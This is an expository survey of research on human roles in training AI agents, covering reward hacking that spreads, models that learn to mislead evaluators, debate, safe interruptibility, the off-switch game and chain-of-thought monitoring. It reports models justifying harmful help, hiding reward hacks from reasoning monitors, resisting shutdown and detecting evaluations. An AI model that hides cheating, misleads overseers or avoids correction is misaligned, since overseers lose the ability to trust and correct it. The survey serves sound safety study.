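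The long reasoning also weakened the models' refusals, which tests of ability alone would have missed. Although the training data was about mathematics, the models often justified helping with harmful requests, for example by describing them as educational. Such justifications appeared in 6.3% of the original model's responses, 31.0% after training on answers alone and 67.3% after training on long reasoning. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models learned to keep looking for a way around obstacles, and treated their own refusals as obstacles.

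### Comparing algorithms is not comparing roles

None of these experiments tests human judgement as a reward. A program checked the answers in Chu and colleagues' tasks and compared them with known solutions in Hou and colleagues'. The results show that training against a nearly exact check can generalise well. A reward model trained on people's preferences adds errors, so human judgement as a reward could do worse than these results suggest.

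The fine-tuned models aren't examples of the prior role either, because these experiments tested them alone, not as reference policies. The Diplomacy agents provided more direct evidence for a lasting prior, but they played the same game throughout.

A fair test of the roles would give each method the same human data and then change the task. Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger using nearly the same data, but they tested both on the tasks used in training.

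### What new training makes an agent forget

Generalising also means keeping old abilities while learning new ones. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. RL left the models' other abilities nearly unchanged, while fine-tuning to the same performance on the new task weakened them.

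Their explanation is that RL changes the policy less. Suppose a policy succeeds at a task in three ways, with probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and fails the rest of the time. With a reward for success, ideal RL scales these up in proportion, to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The new policy's divergence from the original is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, the smallest possible for a policy that always succeeds. Imitating someone who always uses the third way gives a divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats.

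The KL divergence between the original and trained policies, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. Changes in the network's parameters explained much less.

Shenfeld and colleagues then compared four methods on the science questions. Fine-tuning a model on its own correct attempts preserved old abilities about as well as RL did. A method that used both right and wrong answers, all from outside sources, caused about as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning. The amount of forgetting therefore depended on whether the model learned from its own attempts. In the image experiment, the researchers could calculate which correct labels were closest to the original policy, and imitating those labels caused even less forgetting than RL.

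Demonstrations should therefore do less damage to the agent's other skills when they resemble what it already tends to do. An expert with unusual habits may teach the new task well but make the agent lose more of those skills. The RL runs used no KL penalty, so the results don't show how much an explicit prior would help.

### What the starting policy allows reward to teach

RL can reinforce only what the agent tries. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and GRPO samples eight attempts at a time. All eight will fail 99.2% of the time. When they do, each gets a reward of zero, which equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the model's update.

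Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure how much this limits training with the coverage coefficient:

C = the largest value of π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) over all prompts x and replies y

Here π₀ is the starting policy and π* is the best KL-regularised policy. A large C means that good replies are rare at the start. Apart from constants, any algorithm that explores by sampling from the model needs at least this many samples:

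min{ C, exp(R/β) }

R is the maximum reward, and β again sets the strength of the KL penalty. The second term appears because the best KL-regularised policy can't raise any reply's probability by more than a factor of exp(R/β).

Suppose a solution takes 20 decisions, and the starting model gets each one right half the time. It finds the whole solution about once in a million attempts, so C is about a million when the KL penalty is weak. Foster and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, exploring one step at a time replaces this figure with the coverage of individual steps, which is 2 here.

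Poor coverage does not have to increase the number of judgements people give. An algorithm that seeks informative replies can learn from roughly d²/ε² judgements, where d is the number of features the policy uses and ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best policy. Poor coverage instead increases the computation needed to find replies worth judging. Foster and colleagues prove these results for a simple class of policies, similar to networks in which training changes only the last layer.

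Demonstrations can supply the missing coverage. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) first measured which problems a model could solve within 256 attempts. They then fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at or beyond that limit before continuing with RL, and repeated this for three rounds. Across five models, the share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points.

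### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model anything it couldn't already do. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After RL, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its pass@1 across the two problems rises from 6% to 45%, but its pass@256 falls from over 99% to 50%.

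Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across several families of open models. RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models did better with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The researchers read the starting model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest school problems it had solved and found valid reasoning for 24, so lucky guesses were not the main reason for its lead. Imitating a stronger model, by contrast, added new ways of reasoning.

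*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses occur on problems the starting model solves only occasionally. RL can make the model settle on one approach to such a problem and lose others that sometimes worked.

Much of the gain from RL training may come from a few decisions. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a starting model write each solution, but used the RL-trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens, which happened about 4% of the time. This raised the starting model's success rate on competition problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the RL-trained model's 19.3%. With 256 attempts per problem, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the RL-trained model solved 61.4%.

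In other results, RL widened the range of problems a model could solve. *AuXSpec* (2026) trains a model to write formal specifications for programs. The RL-trained version solved 96.3% of problems within 256 attempts, compared with 85.7% for the fine-tuned version it started from. It solved 33 problems that the starting version didn't, and failed on only one that the starting version solved.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. A solution that a model finds once in a million attempts is technically within its range, but users would almost never see it. If RL makes the model find that solution routinely, the practical effect is the same as learning something new.

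Combining skills is a harder test. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills, and they often scored above 69% on each but in almost all cases failed on problems that needed two of the skills together. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL extended a model's ability to chain steps from two-part problems to those with three to five parts, but only if the fine-tuning data had included some two-part examples.

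In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-part problems similarly raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on three-part problems from 40.3% to 69.4%. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, had more success without special training on combinations. In an arithmetic game, RL carried over to longer problems and to solutions with unfamiliar structures, although some structures stayed difficult. For an agent that must combine skills at work, demonstrations of whole jobs are a safer choice than drills in each skill.

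### When a reward model leaves its training data

An agent that can still learn in a new situation needs a reward that is still accurate there. Developers usually test a reward model on held-out comparisons from the same kinds of situation as its training data. A model can score well on this test while relying on cues that mean something else in other situations.

Suppose people compare replies to everyday questions and prefer the more detailed reply 80% of the time. A reward model that scores replies only by detail predicts 80% of held-out choices correctly. If people in emergencies prefer the less detailed reply 70% of the time, the same reward model predicts only 30% of their choices correctly. Training an agent with this reward model would make its emergency advice worse.

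Ono and colleagues found that the agent's own learning causes a similar shift even if its tasks stay the same. A new situation can add to this problem, because both the questions and the replies are unfamiliar.

The most direct way to check the reward model is to have people compare some of the current agent's attempts in the new situation. This takes more work than reusing old data, but it tests the predictions that training will depend on. Asking people about recordings from the old warehouse wouldn't show whether the reward model is accurate in the new one.

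### A correct reward and the wrong goal

An agent can learn the wrong aim even from a perfect reward. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something that merely coincided with the goal during training. For example, agents trained on the video game CoinRun earned their reward by collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end.

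The reward for collecting the coin was correct throughout. But running to the right and looking for the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, so training didn't favour either aim. Unlike an agent that hacks its reward, one that runs past the coin earns nothing, and if it has stopped learning, the missing reward can't correct it.

Imitation can fail in a similar way. Lin and colleagues' fine-tuned model solved the Sokoban puzzle competently but used commands that the prompt had told it not to use. Varying the commands made the model use the prompt's instructions, and varying the coin's position in training would similarly encourage an agent to look for the coin.

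The other roles may not prevent the error. An agent that confidently pursues the wrong goal may not ask an adviser for help. A reference policy trained on the same levels might also favour running to the right. A constraint could prevent some of the harm if its designers anticipated what a competent agent with the wrong goal would do.

### Reward hacking that spreads

Cheating can carry over to new situations, as skill can. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, it carried over from arithmetic to ordinary programming. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that recent evidence suggests reward hacking is highly generalisable.

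A more serious possibility is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of misconduct leads it to misbehave in unrelated ways. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic connected this to reward hacking in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, followed it up outside a company's production training in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The "some" in the title suggests a more limited effect.

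If hacking does spread in this way, a flawed test in one training task can affect the agent's behavior outside that task. A developer who tolerates a coding agent that occasionally games its tests, expecting reviewers to catch bad code, would be making a mistake if the same training also made the agent less honest with its users.

Remedies also have to carry over to new situations. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers, so a model might behave well in ordinary tests but misbehave when a prompt resembles the tasks in which it learned to cheat. The same concern applies to inoculation prompting, which permits or requests the bad behaviour during training so that the model doesn't learn to do it unasked. The model may instead learn to link the behaviour to that wording, in which case similar wording could bring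 it back.

Ordinary audits may miss such problems. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment as severe as it later found. It could not identify a single cause, but it found that biased reasoning had become less common across successive models, and it suspects that changes to its training environments helped. Anthropic has since added tests that target the behaviour directly, including a hacking exercise that the model can't solve without exceeding its permissions.

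## Which role keeps human oversight working as agents grow more capable?

Each role relies on a different human ability, and a capable agent may surpass any of them. A limit enforced by a program depends least on people keeping up with the agent. The critic role lets people supervise work they couldn't do themselves, but if their judgement fails, the reward can keep rising with no sign of the failure. When an audit misses a problem, people can still fix it later if they recognise the mistake and the agent accepts correction.

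### What each role asks of people

| Role | What people must be able to do | What happens when they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Perform the task | The agent stays near human performance |
| Advisor | Know a better action in time | The agent follows bad advice or stops asking |
| Critic | Tell good results from bad ones | Reward rises while results get worse |
| Constraint | Foresee what to forbid | The agent finds a harmful action that no rule covers |

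Demonstrating the task is usually the first human role to fail, since nobody can demonstrate a repair that no engineer knows how to make. This failure is fairly harmless because developers can tell when they have run out of demonstrations.

Advice also fails early, partly because people are too slow. An engineer who needs an hour to find the right move is little help to an agent that must act within a second. When advice fails, it is harder to notice, because the agent may keep following advice that has become worse than its own plan. EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026) reports a Google DeepMind test in which researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro plausible but wrong suggestions. The model's pass rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. Warning it about bad suggestions recovered only part of the loss.

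The weight agents give to advice may also depend little on its quality. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, told open language models that a professor, a friend or a dog favoured a certain answer to a multiple-choice question. Each hint raised the log-odds of that answer by a roughly constant amount. A shift of 2, for example, would raise an answer's probability from 10% to 45%, or from 50% to 88%. The shift persisted even when the prompt described the source as inaccurate or warned the model not to trust it.

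A rule against deleting backups is as clear for a strong agent as for a weak one. But as an agent's abilities grow, a list of forbidden actions covers less of what it can do, because people fail to foresee some of the actions they should forbid.

People should still be able to judge an agent's results after they can no longer produce those results themselves. MONA requires more, because its overseers have to judge a step before they see its results.

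### When training makes people worse judges

Training an agent to win approval can make its mistakes harder to see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two 7-billion-parameter language models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

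The researchers trained the question-answering model against either a reward model built for that task or one trained on general chat preferences. The programming model earned a reward if its code passed the problem's two simplest tests, a check similar to the students' own. The table gives percentages before and after this training.

| | Answers, task-specific reward | Answers, general reward | Programs |
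|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' error rate, before | 42.9 | 40.8 | 31.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, after | 58.5 | 48.2 | 45.7 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before | 41.0 | 46.7 | 29.6 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, after | 65.1 | 70.2 | 47.9 |

Approval rose by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so the evaluators were not careless. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests a student wrote. The question-answering model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence.

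In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in this set-up. The code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward models were never given the passages. The question-answering model could therefore learn only to sound right. After the researchers fixed these faults, used a newer model and made a few other changes, training against the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed near 50% in the original set-up.

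Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three settings, and without human evaluators. The programming experiment had milder faults. Its code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and its tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead.

The error rates in the table are therefore probably higher than ordinary training would produce. They are better evidence about training in which the grader can't see what makes an answer right. People overseeing a very capable agent could be in that position even without a bug. But their agent might know the right answer, which the question-answering model usually couldn't.

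### Help with judging

Since then, researchers have worked on better ways to help evaluators. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers hope each debater will expose flaws that the judge would have missed. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this on claims about COVID-19, with judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views. People judged the claims more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy, and those with mainstream views benefited most, improving by 15.2%.

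The benefit of debate may depend on having a human judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that people corrected their mistakes after hearing a debate, while weaker AI judges did not. Debate helped more where initial confidence was low. Developers who replaced the human judge with a weaker model to save time could lose this correction.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more optimistic about weak judges, but it measures something different, namely whether a weaker judge gives better reward labels to a stronger model's answers with debate than with consultancy or the answer alone. Debate could make a judge's labels more accurate even if the judge rarely changes its mind during a debate.

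The same paper summarises a less encouraging result from Engels and colleagues, who compared four oversight games in 2025, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. For a given gap in skill between overseer and system, overseers succeeded most often in debate, but their success rate fell in all four games as the system grew stronger. Debate seems to raise the level of capability at which human judgement fails without removing the limit. These experiments also mostly concern answers to questions, which are easier to argue about than an agent's thousands of actions.

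### Can people tell whether their feedback helped?

Oversight also requires people to notice when their own corrections have made an agent worse. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested this in *Assessing Policy Updates* with 280 people and an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and marked the actions they would have changed. The system then chose, from a set of trained policies, the one that best matched all their corrections so far.

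An update can agree with the corrections without improving the policy. In a group that received every update automatically, the new policy did better on the board that participants had corrected in 74% of cases, but it did better across 18 different boards in only 65%.

The other participants compared the old and new policies side by side and chose between them. They all knew that updates could make the agent worse. When both policies played on the corrected board, participants rejected only 42.0% of the updates that were harmful overall, which is worse than chance. When the demonstration used the board on which the two policies' scores differed most, they rejected 72.7%.

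People were about equally satisfied with the two kinds of demonstration, and thought the corrected board showed the effect of their feedback more clearly. Asking users whether they feel in control would therefore not have revealed the difference.

A developer couldn't copy the better method directly, because Solomon and colleagues used the true reward to find the most revealing board. A practical substitute would be to show people the situations where the two policies act most differently. This would at least direct their attention to what changed, although policies that behave very differently can perform equally well.

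### Does an agent learn to avoid interruption?

Noticing a mistake doesn't help human overseers if the agent has learned to prevent them from correcting it. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong analysed one way an agent could learn this. They call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, its policy becomes the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it.

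Suppose a warehouse robot can take an indoor aisle, which earns 6 points, or cross the yard, which earns 10. An operator stops it halfway across the yard on half of its trips, for reasons unrelated to its driving, and sends it back with nothing. The result depends on how the robot estimates the value of entering the yard:

Using the next action it actually takes: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

Using the best next action: max(10, 0) = 10

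An algorithm called Sarsa includes the effect of interruptions when it estimates how much reward an action will lead to, so the robot learns to stay indoors, where nobody stops it. Q-learning estimates the reward as if the robot will be free to choose the best action at every later step, so the interruptions don't change its preference for the yard. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under suitable conditions, one of which is that the robot still gets enough uninterrupted practice. They also showed how to modify Sarsa to make it safely interruptible.

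The usual methods for training language models, such as GRPO, learn from the rewards of whole attempts, including any that an interruption cut short, so they are closer to Sarsa here. Leaving interrupted attempts out of training would fix the yard example, because every remaining yard trip earns 10. But if people interrupt when they notice something wrong, the remaining attempts include bad ones that nobody noticed, which training would reinforce.

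RLIF treats each intervention as a penalty, which is deliberately the opposite of safe interruptibility. That makes sense when the only way to avoid interventions is to drive better. An agent that could hide a fault from its supervisor, or disable the stop button, would have another way to avoid the penalty. Safe interruptibility removes a reason to learn such behaviour, but it doesn't give an agent any reason to welcome correction.

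### Why an uncertain agent might defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that does have such a reason. The agent proposes an action worth U to a person, but doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait while the person decides. Switching off is worth 0. If the person knows U and allows the action only when U is positive, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), and

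E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

This holds because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, so its average can't be less than either option's average.

Suppose a coding agent plans to reorganise a database. It estimates a 60% chance that this is worth 10 points to the user and a 40% chance that it is worth −10.

| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch off | 0 |
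| Wait for the user | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Waiting gains the agent 4 points because the user blocks the action in the bad case. An agent that was 99% sure of the good case would gain only 0.1 points by waiting, so even a small loss from the delay could lead it to act without waiting.

People also make mistakes, which weakens the argument further. Let q be the agent's confidence that the action is good, and p the probability that the user decides correctly in either case. Waiting is then worth

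10qp − 10(1 − q)(1 − p) = 10(p + q − 1)

Acting at once is worth 10(2q − 1), so with equal stakes on both sides, waiting is better only when p > q, meaning that the evaluator is more reliable than the agent is confident. If errors were spread evenly over good and bad programs, the error rates that Wen and colleagues measured for programs would make p about 0.69 before training and 0.54 afterwards. An agent with 60% confidence would wait for the evaluator when p is 0.69 but act without waiting when p is 0.54.

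The agent's confidence can also be wrong. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) shows that an agent may ignore a shutdown command if its designers gave it a mistaken model of what people value. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader framework behind the game.) A related objection, described on Arbital, is the problem of fully updated deference. Once an agent has learned all it can about a person's wishes, it learns nothing new from the person's decision and has no reason to wait for it. This does no harm if the agent's model is correct, but if the model leaves out something people care about, the agent stops deferring just when correction matters most.

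This argument also depends on the agent being uncertain about its goal, and an agent trained in the usual way to maximise a fixed reward has no such uncertainty. An off switch used as a constraint avoids all these objections, as long as the agent can't disable it.

### Penalising what an agent writes

People can also oversee a language-model agent through its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, usually by having another model read it. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that reading o3-mini's reasoning could catch reward hacking in programming tasks far better than watching its actions and outputs alone. Encouragingly, GPT-4o could do this monitoring even though it is a weaker model than o3-mini.

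OpenAI's researchers found that penalising agents whenever their reasoning mentioned cheating could improve them under light optimisation. With more training, however, the agents learned to hide their intentions while continuing to cheat.

Google saw a similar effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). But features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

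If the number of hacks grew by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there would have been 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. The number it admitted would have fallen from 89 to 80, so anyone counting only admissions would have concluded that the model was cheating less.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the conclusion that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

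Even without such penalties, written reasoning may become less useful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring this reasoning as a promising but possibly fragile opportunity, and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

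### Training on a signal or keeping it aside

The same human judgement can train an agent or check it, and using it for training makes it less useful as a check. Suppose, as a toy example, that an agent can't solve a problem honestly. At first it fails in 90% of attempts, cheats openly in 9% and cheats without mentioning it in 1%. A pass earns a reward of 1, and training produces the best KL-regularised policy with β = 0.2. A monitor detects only open cheating. Developers can either read its reports and keep them out of training, or cancel the reward whenever it detects a cheat.

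| | Fails honestly | Cheats openly | Cheats silently | Share of cheats detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| After training, monitor kept aside | 6% | 85% | 9% | 90% |
| After training, monitor in the reward | 36% | 4% | 60% | 6% |

Putting the monitor in the reward reduces cheating from 94% of attempts to 64%, but the monitor then misses almost all the cheating that remains. Keeping the monitor out of the reward leaves more cheating at first, but lets developers see that the task or its tests need repair.

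A check can lose its value even if it never enters the reward. If developers train ten versions of a model and release the one that passes, they are selecting for whatever gets past the check. If they adjust the training after every failed test, the effect is similar but slower. Developers therefore need some checks that they consult rarely and don't use to choose between models. Moya and colleagues' audits likewise need separate labels for correcting the policy and for testing whether the correction worked.

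A test that the model recognises is also a weak check, even if nobody has trained on it, because the model may behave differently when it believes the consequences are real. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

### How much human time each role needs

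The number of actions an agent takes can grow much faster than the number of people available to watch it. The table compares a million actions with a hundred million. It roughly assumes that a judgement takes 10 minutes, the limit Wen and colleagues set for judging programs, and that a demonstration takes an hour. Answering a question takes 30 seconds, and the number of questions grows as T^(3/4), where T is the number of actions. This is the rate in Plaut and colleagues' bound when one number describes each situation. Approving an action takes 0.8 seconds, as it did for each frame of Pong.

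| Use of human time | Hours for 1 million actions | Hours for 100 million actions |
|---|---|---|
| Critic: 10,000 judgements, collected once | 1,667 | 1,667 |
| Prior: 1,000 demonstrations, collected once | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Advisor: answering the agent's questions | 264 | 8,333 |
| Constraint: a person approves every action | 222 | 22,222 |
| Constraint: a program enforces a written rule | time to write the rule | time to write the rule |

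The advisor's workload grows even though the agent becomes more independent. The share of actions the agent asks about falls from 3.2% to 1%, but it takes about 100 times as many actions, so the number of questions rises 32-fold. The share would have to fall a hundredfold to keep the advisor's hours constant.

The critic and prior roles seem to need little human time because the table counts only one round of data collection. If the reward model needs new judgements each time the policy changes, every round takes another 1,667 hours. Each judgement also takes longer as the agent's work gets longer, because a person can't review a month of actions in 10 minutes. New demonstrations also take longer as the work gets longer, and eventually people can't produce them.

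Having a person approve every action scales worst, and 0.8 seconds is enough time to review an action only in a simple game. Programs can enforce exact rules at any scale, but someone still has to look for harmful actions that the rules missed.

The number of actions people need to check at random doesn't have to grow with the number the agent takes. If they review n randomly chosen actions and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3/n. Reviewing 3,000 actions without finding a fault therefore gives them 95% confidence that the rate is below about one in a thousand, whether the agent takes a million actions or a hundred million. At 10 minutes each, those reviews take 500 hours. If reviewers accept 47.9% of faulty actions, as they did with faulty programs in Wen and colleagues' experiment, they need to review nearly twice as many.

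Random checks can reveal common faults, but they are impractical for ruling out rare disasters. To show with the same confidence that an agent will cause on average no more than one disaster in a hundred million actions, people would have to review about 300 million actions. Preventing rare disasters requires a limit that holds even when no one is checking the agent's actions.
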